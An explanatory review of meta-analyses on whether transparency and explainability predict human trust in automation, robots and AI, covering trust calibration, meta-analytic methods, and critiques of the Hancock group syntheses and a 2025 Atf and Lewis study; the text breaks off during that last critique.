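# Transparency and explainability as predictors of trust in automation and AI: what the meta-analyses show

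## Trust, transparency and how study results are pooled

Trust in automation is a subject of research in psychology and in human factors, the branch of engineering concerned with how people work with machines. Researchers ask why people accept or refuse a machine's help, and whether their reasons are good. Early studies dealt mostly with aircraft, banks and factories, and later ones included robots, self-driving cars and AI systems that give advice. Researchers have tested many antecedents of trust, meaning factors that might predict or cause it, and have studied transparency more than most. The idea is that people should trust a system more if they can see how it works or get reasons for what it does.

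Individual studies have produced conflicting results on whether transparency and explainability predict trust. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of separate studies into one estimate, and since 2011 several teams have used this method to study trust in robots, automation and AI. Their figures are easy to misread, partly because "trust" covers several different things and partly because of how results from questionnaires and experiments are combined into a single number.

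### What trust means here

One of the most cited definitions comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as an attitude, a person's sense that a machine (or another person) will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and some treat it as an act. Lee and See chose an attitude because they borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance, which is what a person does with the system's output, is a behaviour. Other factors, such as a heavy workload or confidence in one's own skill, also affect whether trust leads to reliance. A pilot may trust the autopilot completely but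 have no time to engage it, and a researcher who took reliance for trust would wrongly conclude that she distrusted it.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, criticize papers on AI ethics for using "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, as if building a reliable system were the same as getting people to trust it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, also distinguish actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which people infer from available cues.

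Suppose a driver uses a navigation app that has good data on city traffic but an out-of-date map of the lanes around her parents' village. The app's trustworthiness is how well it performs in each place, whatever she thinks of it. Her trust is her sense that it will get her there on time. Reliance is following its directions. She may trust the app but leave it off on the way to work because she knows the road, or distrust it but follow it at night in a town where she has nobody to ask. Acceptance is a looser idea. She may keep the app on her phone and have no objection to its routes, whether or not they are any good. If she follows the app in the city and overrules it in the lanes, her trust is well calibrated, which means that it matches what the system can do. Following it down a lane into a flooded ford would be overreliance, which means taking a system's advice when the advice is wrong.

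Suppose the next version of the app draws the village lanes in fine detail from the same old map. She will probably trust it more. Her reliance and acceptance will rise, and her calibration will get worse. Lee and See cite a similar finding, in which pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures.

Poorly calibrated trust causes problems whether it is too high or too low. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and they link it to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust, where trust falls short of what the automation can do, leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also fail to match the system's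 ability in other ways. It may barely change when the system's ability changes a great deal, which Lee and See call poor resolution, or it may apply to the whole system when only one function is unreliable (low specificity).

Studies have found that people's stated trust in AI can differ from their behaviour. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. That preprint would show an advantage for human advisers in a meta-analysis of trust ratings, but almost no difference in a meta-analysis of behaviour.

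Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trusting AI, because trust proper involves good will and commitments that a machine does not have. In their view, people can only rely on an AI as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that the psychological question remains. According to another preprint they cite, people find it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". The questionnaires are meant to measure this everyday attitude.

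### Transparency, explainability and what people want from them

Transparency is how apparent a system's workings, reasons or limits are to its user. Explainability is a system's capacity to give reasons for its outputs that users can understand. Many authors use these overlapping terms interchangeably, but the distinction is useful. Transparency in the strict sense exposes the system's operation itself. An explanation is an account of what the system did, and Duenser and Douglas note that users must still trust the developer that the account is accurate.

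In Lee and See's account, trust depends on three kinds of information: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Transparency mostly supplies information about process, though a display of past errors would count as performance. Operators tend to trust automation if they can both understand its algorithms and see them as capable of doing the job, so someone who understands a bad algorithm has grounds to trust it less.

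One reason many people want transparency is to raise trust, so that systems get used. When Duenser and Douglas sorted 172 papers that discuss trust by the ethical principle at issue, 108 fell under transparency and explainability, against 23 each for the next most common principles, accountability and "reliability and safety". Those 108 papers usually assumed that transparency or explanation will "build trust". Where they had evidence for this, it was unclear, and in some cases transparency lowered trust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents research on trust as a way to increase public acceptance and adoption of AI, although it also counts excessive dependence on automation as a failure.

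The other reason for transparency is to let users judge when to trust a system. Lee and See tell designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Their advice includes showing the automation's past performance and revealing intermediate results in a form operators can follow. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice if people can tell when to depend on it, and they call such a system trustable, as distinct from trustworthy.

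The US defence research agency DARPA took the same line when it set up its explainable AI programme, which started in May 2017 and made the abbreviation XAI common. In its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the agency asked for techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe the intended system as one that can give its rationale, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. They planned to measure appropriate trust in experiments with users, along with satisfaction, task performance and the accuracy of the user's mental picture of the system. The qualifier "appropriate" is easy to lose, though, and the summary of their article omits it, saying that the teams assess how well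 explanations improve "user understanding, user trust, and user task performance".

The two aims agree when people initially trust a good system too little, because raising their trust also makes it better calibrated. They conflict when the system is poor or people already trust it too much. This makes a pooled correlation between transparency and trust hard to interpret. If explanations did exactly what DARPA wanted, trust would rise in systems that deserved it and fall in systems that did not, so the correlation averaged over good and bad systems could be near zero even though the explanations had succeeded. We would expect a strongly positive correlation both from explanations that inform people and from explanations that merely impress them.

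Duenser and Douglas cite Reinhardt's argument that transparency should reduce the need for trust. People need trust when they are uncertain, and a user who can inspect and control everything is less uncertain.

### How a meta-analysis works

The standard guide in medicine is the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews evidence about health care. Its statistics chapter, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), describes a two-stage process in which reviewers compute the same summary statistic for every study, then take a weighted average. The chapter opens with a section headed "Do not start here!", because an average of badly chosen studies can be seriously misleading however good the statistics are.

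Reviewers first fix a question, write down which studies are eligible, search for them and extract the numbers. The eligibility rules matter a lot for transparency and trust, because reviewers have to decide whether a questionnaire item about "clarity" measures transparency, and whether a study that recorded only how often people followed advice measured trust.

**Converting to one effect size.** Studies report their results in different forms. A survey gives a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1; an experiment gives two average trust ratings, one for people who got an explanation and one for people who did not. To combine them, reviewers convert everything to one scale. Take an invented experiment in which half the participants get an explanation, and having one correlates with rated trust at 0.20. With equal groups the standardized difference d, the gap between the two averages in units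 of the standard deviation, is approximately

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.40 / 0.98 = 0.41.

A correlation of 0.2 between getting an explanation and trust corresponds to a gap of about half a point on a seven-point trust scale, if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The explanation is associated with 4% of the variance in trust (the square of the correlation), so the other 96% has to do with something else. If we pick one user at random who got an explanation and one who didn't, the first will report more trust about 61 times in 100, assuming the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. With a useless explanation, it would be 50 times in 100. An effect of this size is large enough to matter over thousands of users, but too small to notice by watching two of them.

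*Converting from d to r to z* (Pustejovsky, 2014) points out that statisticians disagree about what a correlation converted from d should estimate. On one approach, it is the correlation between trust and being in one group or the other. On the approach of the psychologists Hunter and Schmidt, it is the correlation between trust and a continuous variable underlying the groups, which the simple conversion underestimates. For example, if the two groups came from splitting a bell-shaped variable at its midpoint, a correlation of 0.20 with group membership would correspond to about 0.25 with the variable itself. Neither approach fits experiments on explanation well, because the experimenter decides how much the two conditions differ. Comparing a long, careful explanation with no explanation gives a bigger d than comparing a single sentence with none.

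Suppose a meta-analysis includes a study of 100 people that found a correlation of 0.40 and a study of 900 people that found 0.10. Their plain average is 0.25. But the larger study has much less sampling error, and the usual method weights each study by the inverse of its variance, 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of its result. The larger study then counts about nine times as much, and the average drops to 0.13.

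That calculation is a fixed-effect model, which assumes that both studies estimate one true correlation and differ from it only by chance. This is hard to believe for explanations, since there is no obvious reason why explaining a film recommendation and explaining a cancer diagnosis would affect trust equally. A random-effects model assumes instead that each study has its own true effect and that these effects vary around a mean with a standard deviation of tau. Each study's weight becomes 1/(SE² + tau²), which gives smaller studies relatively more influence and widens the confidence interval, according to Cochrane (2022) training slides. With a tau of 0.10, the study of 900 people counts less than twice as much as the study of 100, and the average of the two is 0.21 instead of 0.13. The example is extreme, but it shows why it matters which model a meta-analysis used and whether its small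 studies gave larger results than its big ones.

**Heterogeneity.** Suppose the random-effects average over all 150 studies is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.01 and a tau of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval, 0.18 to 0.22, shows how precisely the average is estimated. The true effects of single studies vary much more. About 95% of them should fall within the prediction interval, which is 0.20 plus or minus about two taus, or roughly 0 to 0.40. A company that adds explanations to one product could therefore see no effect or one twice the average.

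Meta-analyses often report I-squared instead, the share of the variation between study results that comes from true differences and not from sampling error. I-squared depends on the size of the studies as well as on the spread of the effects, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that effects vary widely. In the invented collection it would be about 68%, but with 2,000 people in each study and the same tau it would be about 96%. In *Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity*, Borenstein recommends using the standard deviation and the prediction interval to describe how much effects vary, and compares them to exam marks. In a class that averages 50 points, a standard deviation of 5 puts most students between 40 and 60, and one of 20 puts them between 10 and 90. Both tau and I-squared are uncertain when there are few studies, so Cochrane standards tell reviewers to avoid simple cut-offs for "high"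 heterogeneity.

Some psychologists report a credibility interval, which serves much the same purpose as the prediction interval but often covers only 80% of effects. In the example, an 80% interval would run from 0.07 to 0.33, which excludes zero, so the percentage used is worth checking.

Trust questionnaires are noisy, since the same person would tick slightly different boxes on another day. This noise pulls correlations towards zero. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the scale's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If the trust scale has a reliability of 0.81, the square root is 0.90 and the pooled correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.22. If people also rated the system's transparency on a scale with the same reliability, the correction applies twice and gives 0.25.

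The size of the correction depends on which reliability is used. Lee and See quote two for Rotter's scale of trust in other people: 0.76 for consistency within one sitting and 0.56 for agreement between two sittings seven months apart. The pooled 0.20 becomes 0.23 with the first and 0.27 with the second. Authors usually write rho for a corrected correlation, which estimates what a questionnaire with no random error would find. Comparing one review's rho with another's uncorrected r makes the first look stronger than it is. The correction accounts only for random noise. If something pushes people's answers on both scales in the same direction, dividing by a number below one enlarges that effect too.

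Publication bias arises because journals prefer clear results and authors leave unclear ones unpublished. In a study of 100 people, a correlation must reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant by the usual test; with 900 people, about 0.07 is enough. So if only significant results were published, every published study of that smaller size with a positive result would show a correlation of about 0.20 or more, even if the true correlation were 0.10. Reviewers check for this bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Without bias, the points should form a symmetrical funnel that is wide where the studies are small. A gap on the low side among the small studies suggests missing results. Egger's regression is the common test for this asymmetry, and other methods estimate what the average would be if the gap were filled.

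None of these checks is decisive. Small studies may find larger effects for legitimate reasons. For instance, a laboratory study with 60 participants can use a more elaborate explanation than an online experiment with 1,000. Some reviews instead report a "fail-safe N", the number of unpublished null results needed to make the average non-significant. With 150 studies averaging 0.20, that number would be very large, but it would not show whether the true average is 0.20 or 0.12.

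### Surveys and experiments

A pooled correlation can come from studies that did not manipulate transparency. Suppose 1,000 customers of a bank rate how transparent its fraud-warning system is and how much they trust it, and the two ratings correlate at 0.20. Transparency may have raised their trust. But the ratings would also correlate if customers who already trusted the system rated it as more transparent, or if those it had once protected from a thief rated everything about it highly. People also differ in their general inclination to trust, as Lee and See stress, and in how readily they give high ratings on any scale. Either difference would produce a correlation without any effect of transparency on trust.

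An experiment removes these alternatives by random allocation. If the bank shows reasons for its warnings to a random half of its customers, then prior trust, past experience and habits of ticking boxes will be about equal in both halves, and a difference in trust larger than chance would produce must come from the version they saw. The experiment can't identify which feature of that version caused the difference, because the one with reasons is also longer and perhaps looks more polished, and people may respond to that. Gunning and Aha's plan for testing DARPA's systems included a condition with partial explanations to find out which features of an explanation make the difference.

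Experiments can have the same problem as surveys. Researchers often ask participants afterwards how transparent the system seemed, then correlate that rating with trust. The correlation comes from an experiment, but participants were not randomly assigned to find the system transparent, so it is no better evidence of cause than the bank's survey.

Unlike most experiments, surveys include people who have used a system over time. Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, distinguish the trust a person forms before using a particular system from the trust that develops in use, and a half-hour experiment captures mostly the beginning of that process. This is a reason to want both kinds of study, but not to average them without comment. If experiments gave 0.10 and surveys gave 0.40, a collection with two experiments for every survey would average about 0.20, which matches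 neither result. Reviewers can avoid this by reporting the two designs separately, provided they recorded which design each study used.

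## Syntheses of trust in robots, automation and AI, 2011 to 2021

Between 2011 and 2021, Peter Hancock's research group at the University of Central Florida and its partners published four linked meta-analyses of trust in machines. The first covered robots, the second automation in general, the third robots again with newer studies, and the fourth AI. They offer little on transparency. The results tables of the 2011 synthesis have no row for transparency, feedback, explanation or communication, and the abstracts of the other three give no figure for any of them. The four are still useful here because they estimate how strongly trust is associated with the machine's characteristics, particularly its performance. However, readers can easily mistake an average over many features for evidence about one of them.

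### The human, the machine and the context

All four syntheses group the antecedents of trust by whether they belong to the person, the machine or the setting in which the two interact. Hancock, Billings and colleagues developed this scheme for *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011) by reading earlier work and asking experts from the military, industry and universities what might affect trust. The US Army Research Laboratory published a longer version of the study, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), which lists the factors in each group.

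The robot group is divided into performance, which includes reliability, predictability, failure rates, false alarms and level of automation, and attributes, which include the robot's type, personality, human likeness, adaptability and proximity to the person. The human group covers abilities and experience, such as expertise and workload, and traits, such as self-confidence and a general propensity to trust. The environment group, which the later papers call context, covers the team, including its culture, and the task, including its complexity and whether the person has to multitask.

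Transparency does not appear in these lists. The experts did suggest that communication might affect trust, and the Army report lists that suggestion under team collaboration. A transparent robot ought to improve several of the listed factors, but they belong to different groups. Suppose a search robot shows its operator the route it plans to take. She can now predict its movements, and predictability counts as robot performance. She also better understands what is going on around her, which is situation awareness, a human ability in this scheme. She and the robot's other operators may also come to share a picture of the task, and the scheme puts shared mental models under environment. A reviewer could reasonably code a study of that display in any of the three groups.

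Lee and See's account of trust distinguishes information about performance, process and purpose. Hancock's scheme has an obvious place for information about performance but none for the other two kinds, and transparency mostly supplies information about process.

The literature search had the same gap. The team first searched for studies using "robot", "trust" and "human-robot interaction", then ran narrower searches that paired "robot" and "trust" with 21 further terms, among them "false alarm", "anthropomorphism", "culture" and "situation awareness". None of the 21 was transparency, explanation, feedback or communication. The broad search could still have found studies of robots that explained themselves, so the team may not have missed any, but it didn't search for them specifically, as it did for studies of false alarms.

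### What the 2011 synthesis found

According to the Army report, the team excluded 149 of the 168 articles it had collected. Of these, 78 concerned trust in something other than a robot, 42 contained no data, 23 had data but no measure of trust as an outcome, and six did not report enough to calculate an effect. The remaining 19 papers were published between 1996 and 2010. Ten of them supplied 69 correlations between trust and some factor. Twelve papers, two of which described the same data, reported experiments that supplied 47 standardized differences.

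Hancock and colleagues kept the correlations and the experimental differences apart. The intervals below are the 95% confidence intervals they published.

| Factors | Correlation with trust (r) | Difference in experiments (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31), 10 studies | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.89), 11 studies |
| Robot | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31), 8 studies | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.85), 8 studies |
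| Robot performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43), 5 studies | 0.71 (no interval), 2 studies |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15), 5 studies | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65), 8 studies |
| Human | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19), 7 studies | −0.02 (no interval), 2 studies |
| Environment | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20), 4 studies | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71), 5 studies |
| Transparency, feedback, explanation or communication | no row | no row |

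The authors concluded that the robot itself, and above all its performance, has the largest influence on trust. The correlations seem to support this, at 0.34 for performance and only 0.03 for attributes. Performance also has the largest effect in the experiments, but by a smaller margin and based on only two studies, with d values of 0.71 and 0.74. The first is a 2008 doctoral dissertation by Jennifer Ross with "multiple decision aids" in its title. The inclusion rules excluded studies of decision aids that were not robots, though these aids may have belonged to a robot. The similarity of the two results is encouraging, but two studies are not enough to rank performance above attributes, where eight experiments average 0.47 and the interval reaches 0.65.

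For attributes, the experimental and correlational evidence disagree. By the usual conversion, the experiments' d of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23, but the correlational studies found 0.03. The experimenters may have chosen strong contrasts. Judging by their titles, several of the pooled experiments varied whether a robot was physically present or compared a humanoid robot with a character on a computer. Those differences are larger than most of the ones people notice between robots. For performance, the two kinds of evidence agree almost exactly, since the experiments' d of 0.71 converts to a correlation of 0.33.

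The published intervals also look too narrow. Their widths match a calculation that counts only sampling error, the chance variation that comes from which people took part, and leaves out the very large differences between studies. For the correlations between trust and robot performance, the variance between study results was 0.43, of which sampling error explained 0.01. Including all of that variance gives an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9, compared with the published 0.25 to 0.43. For all factors together, the interval becomes about 0.03 to 0.49. The five performance studies may well show, as one would expect, that people trust reliable robots more, but the average correlation of 0.34 is a very imprecise estimate of how much more.

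Prediction intervals show the same problem more clearly. Across all factors, the remaining variance of 0.13 means a tau of 0.36, so the true correlations of individual studies could lie between about −0.45 and 0.97. The authors note that a large leftover variance can result from having few studies, and estimates of tau from five or ten studies are indeed poor. The experimental results are more robust. The same recalculation for the overall d of 0.71 gives an interval of about 0.4 to 1.0, which is wider than the published one but still well above zero.

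The paper also has two smaller problems. The text plays down the environment on the grounds that its confidence interval includes zero, but the table gives the interval as 0.02 to 0.20. For human factors, the paper reports an average difference of −0.02 from two experiments with differences of 0.01 and −0.88. That average is possible only if the second study carries about 3% of the weight, so either that study was tiny or there is a misprint.

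These limitations are common in a first synthesis of a young field. The 2011 meta-analysis repeatedly acknowledges that its data are thin, and it cautions that the small effects for human factors may reflect missing research. Even with a separate row for transparency, it could not have estimated that effect with any precision, because dividing the robot-related factors into two groups already left only two experiments on performance.

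Nearly all the trust scores were people's own ratings, taken once after a session with the robot. The Army report says participants usually stated whether they would trust a robot in a risky situation, without being in one. It calls the evidence "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers do in the field.

It also describes a case where soldiers did have something to lose. A robotic weapon system called SWORD went to Iraq in 2007, and although it was fully operational, soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to behave safely. The journal version traces their distrust to unexpected movements caused by technical faults. Both versions treat the episode as a trust problem and recommend training that encourages trust in specific robots. But given those faults, the soldiers' distrust may have been well calibrated in Lee and See's terms, and the remedy would be to fix them.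 A display that showed why the weapon had moved might have lowered their trust further, with good reason.

### From robots to automation

The second synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016), was not limited to robots. According to its abstract, it drew 164 comparisons between groups from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16. Thirty experiments is still a modest number, but it is more than twice as many as in the 2011 synthesis.

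The overall effect was 0.48 in the group comparisons and 0.34 in the correlations. The first figure is a g, which is a d corrected slightly for small samples. In the same order, the effects were 0.53 and 0.41 for automation factors and 0.49 and 0.16 for human factors. There were too few effects to calculate a figure for environmental factors. The abstract gives no confidence intervals and no separate figure for reliability, transparency or feedback.

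In the 2011 robot studies, experiments found larger effects for machine-related factors than correlational studies did. Here the order is reversed, since a g of 0.53 converts to a correlation of about 0.26, well below the 0.41 from the correlational studies. One possible reason is that people who like a system tend to rate everything about it highly, which inflates only the correlations. Another is that the correlational studies covered different factors from the experiments. Two category averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

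In 2011, the estimated effect of human factors on trust in robots was about zero, based on two experiments. Five years later, a wider search covering automation gave an experimental effect of 0.49 for human factors, close to the 0.53 for characteristics of the automation itself. Automation may differ from robots in this respect, but the earlier result was probably due largely to a shortage of studies, as the 2011 paper had suggested. Transparency had no separate estimate in 2011, so its effect could likewise have been large, small or zero.

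### The updates on robots and AI

The third synthesis, *Evolving Trust in Robots* by Hancock and colleagues, appeared online in 2020 and extended the 2011 study with later research on robots. According to the abstract, the team again found support for the three categories, identified additional significant factors within each, and developed a new model of how the factors interact. The abstract gives no effect sizes or number of studies.

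Koren, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek (2022), in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, a study of people who exercised with a robot or a computer as their coach, summarize the results in words. They report that the robot's characteristics again mattered more than the person's, but that human factors, such as satisfaction with the interaction, were now significant too. It is odd to call satisfaction an antecedent of trust, because people judge both at about the same time, after dealing with the robot, so either judgement could produce the other. The same problem affects after-the-fact ratings of transparency.

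Robot research on transparency existed by 2020, and the reference list of *Evolving Trust in Robots* includes some of it. The list has a 2014 conference paper by Sanders, Wixon and Schafer on how transparency and the mode of communication affect trust in a robot, a 2016 paper on lights that show what a mobile robot is doing, and a 2017 article on using transparency to support situation awareness with a military robot. But the list mixes sources of data with background reading, including theory papers that could not supply an effect size, so a paper's inclusion in it is no evidence that its results entered an average.

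*Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Kaplan and colleagues, is the last of the four and appeared online in 2021 and in print in 2023. It drew on 65 articles and kept the scheme with AI in place of the machine, covering human characteristics and abilities, the AI's performance and attributes, and the task. It also compared chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no body or character. Every category examined was a significant predictor of trust, as were many individual factors. The abstract names two of these factors, reliability and anthropomorphism (humanlike looks or manners), but gives no effect size for either. It does not mention transparency or explanation.

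"Significant" here means that an effect is unlikely to be exactly zero. With 65 articles, a pooled effect could be significant but too small to matter. The abstract alone therefore doesn't show whether reliability affects trust more than anthropomorphism does, or whether either affects it more than a good explanation would.

One research group designed the scheme and then applied it repeatedly to overlapping subjects, so the four syntheses should not count as four separate confirmations of it. The 2020 paper extended the 2011 one, and robots are among the four uses of AI in the 2021 paper, so some studies may have contributed more than once. Finding a significant effect in each of the three broad categories is also a weak test of the scheme, because almost anything that affects trust must belong to the person, the machine or the circumstances.

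### What an average over a category can tell a designer

Machine characteristics correlated with trust at 0.24 in the 2011 synthesis and 0.41 in the 2016 one, but neither figure applies to displaying a machine's reasons. For example, if a hospital is buying software that helps nurses decide which patients to see first, the supplier cannot cite either figure as evidence that a more expensive version that displays its reasons will raise trust.

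The average of 0.24 for robots combines 0.34 for performance with 0.03 for attributes. The better guide to the effect of displaying a robot's reasons would be 0.34 if it works like an improvement in reliability, and 0.03 if it works like a change in personality. The average weights features by how often researchers had studied them, and in 2011 transparency had no visible share in it. A hospital that used the average to predict the effect of a text box displaying a robot's reasons would be relying on results about failure rates and humanoid faces.

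An average can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. The Army report cites research in which people with high self-confidence were less likely to trust robotic systems, and other research in which extroverts trusted more than introverts. These effects partly cancel when pooled. The low correlation of 0.09 for human factors could mean that personal characteristics hardly matter, or that several of them matter a good deal but in different directions. For some factors, the direction of the effect is arbitrary. A positive effect of reliability means that people trust reliable robots more, but whether an effect of "culture" or "task type" is positive depends on which culture or task the reviewer lists first.

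Transparency's effects on trust are likely to offset each other even when transparency is analysed on its own, since a good explanation should raise trust in a sound system and lower it in a faulty one. A category average would then mix that result with a dozen others.

Even when factors are reported separately, they are hard to compare because, as with explanations, the size of an experimental effect depends on how big a change the experimenter made. A robot that fails on half its tasks will lose a lot of trust compared with one that never fails, while a robot that fails on 8% will lose barely any compared with one that fails on 5%. Both comparisons would go into the average for reliability. Part of the gap between 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes may therefore exist because experimenters found it easier to make a robot dramatically unreliable than dramatically likeable. Later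 syntheses that estimate the correlation of transparency or explainability with trust in AI put it at about 0.2 to 0.26. This is lower than the 0.34 for robot performance in 2011, but the machines and studies differ and the spread around 0.34 is enormous, so the comparison can't show which factor is more strongly related to trust.

A category average can help with the coarser decision of whether to test particular features at all. The experiments of 2011 and 2016 make it reasonable to believe that changes to the machine often change people's stated trust in it, so trust doesn't seem to depend entirely on the user's personality. That justifies spending money on testing particular features, but the average can't replace those tests.

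### Trust "as they require"

The abstract of *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* concludes that some of the factors that influence trust have no bearing on AI performance. It adds that designers will be able to use the findings to build systems that "elicit higher or lower levels of trust, as they require".

The second statement assumes that the pooled associations are causal, so that changing the feature will change trust. This is a fair assumption for factors that experimenters manipulated, but a guess for correlations between ratings. The statement also treats trust as a single level that goes up and down, whereas people can trust a system for one job and distrust it for another. Finally, it bases the target level of trust on the designer's requirement, whereas Lee and See would base it on the system's ability.

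The difference between trust and trustworthiness matters most for factors that don't affect performance. Making a system more reliable raises both, so a positive correlation between reliability and trust is roughly what we would hope to see. But giving a chatbot a friendly name and a face can raise trust without changing the quality of its answers.

A hypothetical chatbot answers 100 medical questions and gets 70 right. Users can't tell good answers from bad ones and follow 60% of each, or 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones. After the designers add a face, users follow 70%, or 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones. Trust has gone up, but more people are harmed as well as helped. Now suppose the designers replace the face with explanations that help users spot mistakes, and users follow the same 49 right answers but only 6 wrong ones. They now follow 55 answers in all, down from the original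 60, and might well report less trust on a questionnaire, so a designer who required higher trust would choose the face.

The phrase can be read more charitably, since it includes lower trust as well as higher. A designer could use these findings responsibly, for example by removing the face from a chatbot that people believe too readily. One line about applications in an abstract is also weak evidence of what its authors think. The same research group wrote in the 2011 paper that changing a robot's design could reduce poor calibration, and in *Evolving Trust in Robots* that its findings could promote "appropriate levels of trust".

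The effect sizes in these syntheses can't distinguish warranted trust from unwarranted trust. In the 2011 paper, a more positive effect meant more trust, whether or not the robot deserved it. The paper recommended research that would compare people's perceptions of a robot with its actual capabilities, and measure people's behavior as well as what they say.

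## Atf and Lewis on explainability and trust in 90 studies

The Hancock group's averages combined many features of a machine, whereas Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis covers only explainability. In an earlier essay, Atf and Lewis wrote that numerous studies had found that explanations either made no difference to users' trust or reduced it, and they suggested four possible reasons. People may already hold opposing views, find the explanations too technical, see them as attempts at manipulation, or distrust any explanation that comes from an AI.

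In the meta-analysis, published in *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* in 2025, the average correlation between explainability and trust is about 0.2. This is believable as a rough average, but the article leaves out much of what a reader would need to know about the underlying studies.

### The search and the selection

Atf and Lewis searched the research databases Scopus, IEEE and Web of Science for computing journal articles and conference papers from 2017 to 2024 with both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search returned 1,305 records: 510 from Scopus, 493 from Web of Science and 302 from IEEE. The total is the sum of the three, so a paper that appears in two databases may be counted twice.

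This search leaves out a lot of relevant work. It would miss an experiment on "explanations" or "transparency" that didn't also use the word "explainability", and a study in a psychology journal that the databases don't class as computing. Requiring "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords could also favour positive results, because researchers who measured ten outcomes and found no difference in trust have little reason to mention it in a short abstract.

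Next, Atf and Lewis excluded every study that did not report the main statistical indicators or "did not use correct statistical methods", a phrase they do not define. Their examples of indicators include the sample size, mean, variance, correlation coefficient and composite reliability. Composite reliability measures how consistent the items in a questionnaire scale are with one another, and researchers usually report it when they fit a statistical model to survey answers. An experimenter comparing two versions of a screen would rarely calculate it, so surveys would have passed more easily than experiments if Atf and Lewis applied the list strictly.

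Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, reports the kind of survey that would fit these criteria. Each of 342 AI users in South Korea chose a system they had used and rated its explainability, its accuracy and their trust in it. A survey like this can show that the ratings are correlated, but not that explanations caused the trust.

The selection left 90 studies, about 7% of the records. Atf and Lewis sort them by topic: 22 on algorithmic transparency and reducing bias, 18 on the design of explanation interfaces, 17 on data governance and ethics, and 33 on a mixture of subjects. They do not say how many of the 90 were experiments.

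Atf and Lewis do not identify the 90 studies in the text. The article has only 52 numbered citations, so at least 38 of the pooled studies are not cited. Another team could repeat the search but would have to guess which 90 studies Atf and Lewis kept, and it could not check the average without each study's correlation.

### The average and the spread around it

The fixed-effect model, which assumes a single true correlation between explainability and trust, gives 0.204 (95% confidence interval 0.194 to 0.214). The random-effects model, which lets the true correlation differ between studies, gives 0.196 (0.174 to 0.218). The random-effects estimate is better here because the studies cover such different systems. The methods section does not mention a correction for measurement error in the questionnaires, so 0.196 is best compared with other uncorrected correlations.

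In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.196 corresponds to a standardized difference of about 0.40.

The article gives an I-squared of 78.3%, so most of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies. It also gives a tau-squared of 0.009 but no prediction interval, which we can work out. Tau is the square root of 0.009, or about 0.095. Software usually pools correlations on a transformed scale, called Fisher's z, on which 0.196 becomes 0.199 and its standard error is about 0.012. The 95% prediction interval on that scale is

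0.199 ± 1.96 × √(0.009 + 0.012²) = 0.199 ± 0.187,

which converts back to correlations from about 0.01 to 0.37. In standardized differences, that is a range from 0.02 to 0.80.

If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about one in seven is below 0.10, about one in eight is above 0.30, and only about 2% are below zero. This fits poorly with the essay by Atf and Lewis, in which studies that found no effect or a decrease in trust were common enough to need explaining, a question the meta-analysis does not return to. Chance can account for some of these results, since a study of 100 people will find a negative correlation about 16% of the time when the true one is 0.10. But if explanations often do reduce trust, the meta-analysis's search and selection rules probably missed many of the studies that show it.

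### Two sets of results

The article reports the random-effects result twice, with different numbers.

| | In the results table and the text below it | Later in the same section |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.196 | 0.194 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.174 to 0.218 | 0.174 to 0.210 |
| Z value | 17.126 | 7.68 |

The Z value is the estimate divided by its standard error. The numbers in the left-hand column agree with each other, but those in the right-hand column don't. A Z of 7.68 would give an interval of about 0.15 to 0.24, while the printed interval would need a Z of about 20. The discussion and the conclusion both use 0.194, so people who cite the article will quote either figure. A copying error could explain the mismatch, since 0.194 is also the lower limit of the fixed-effect interval.

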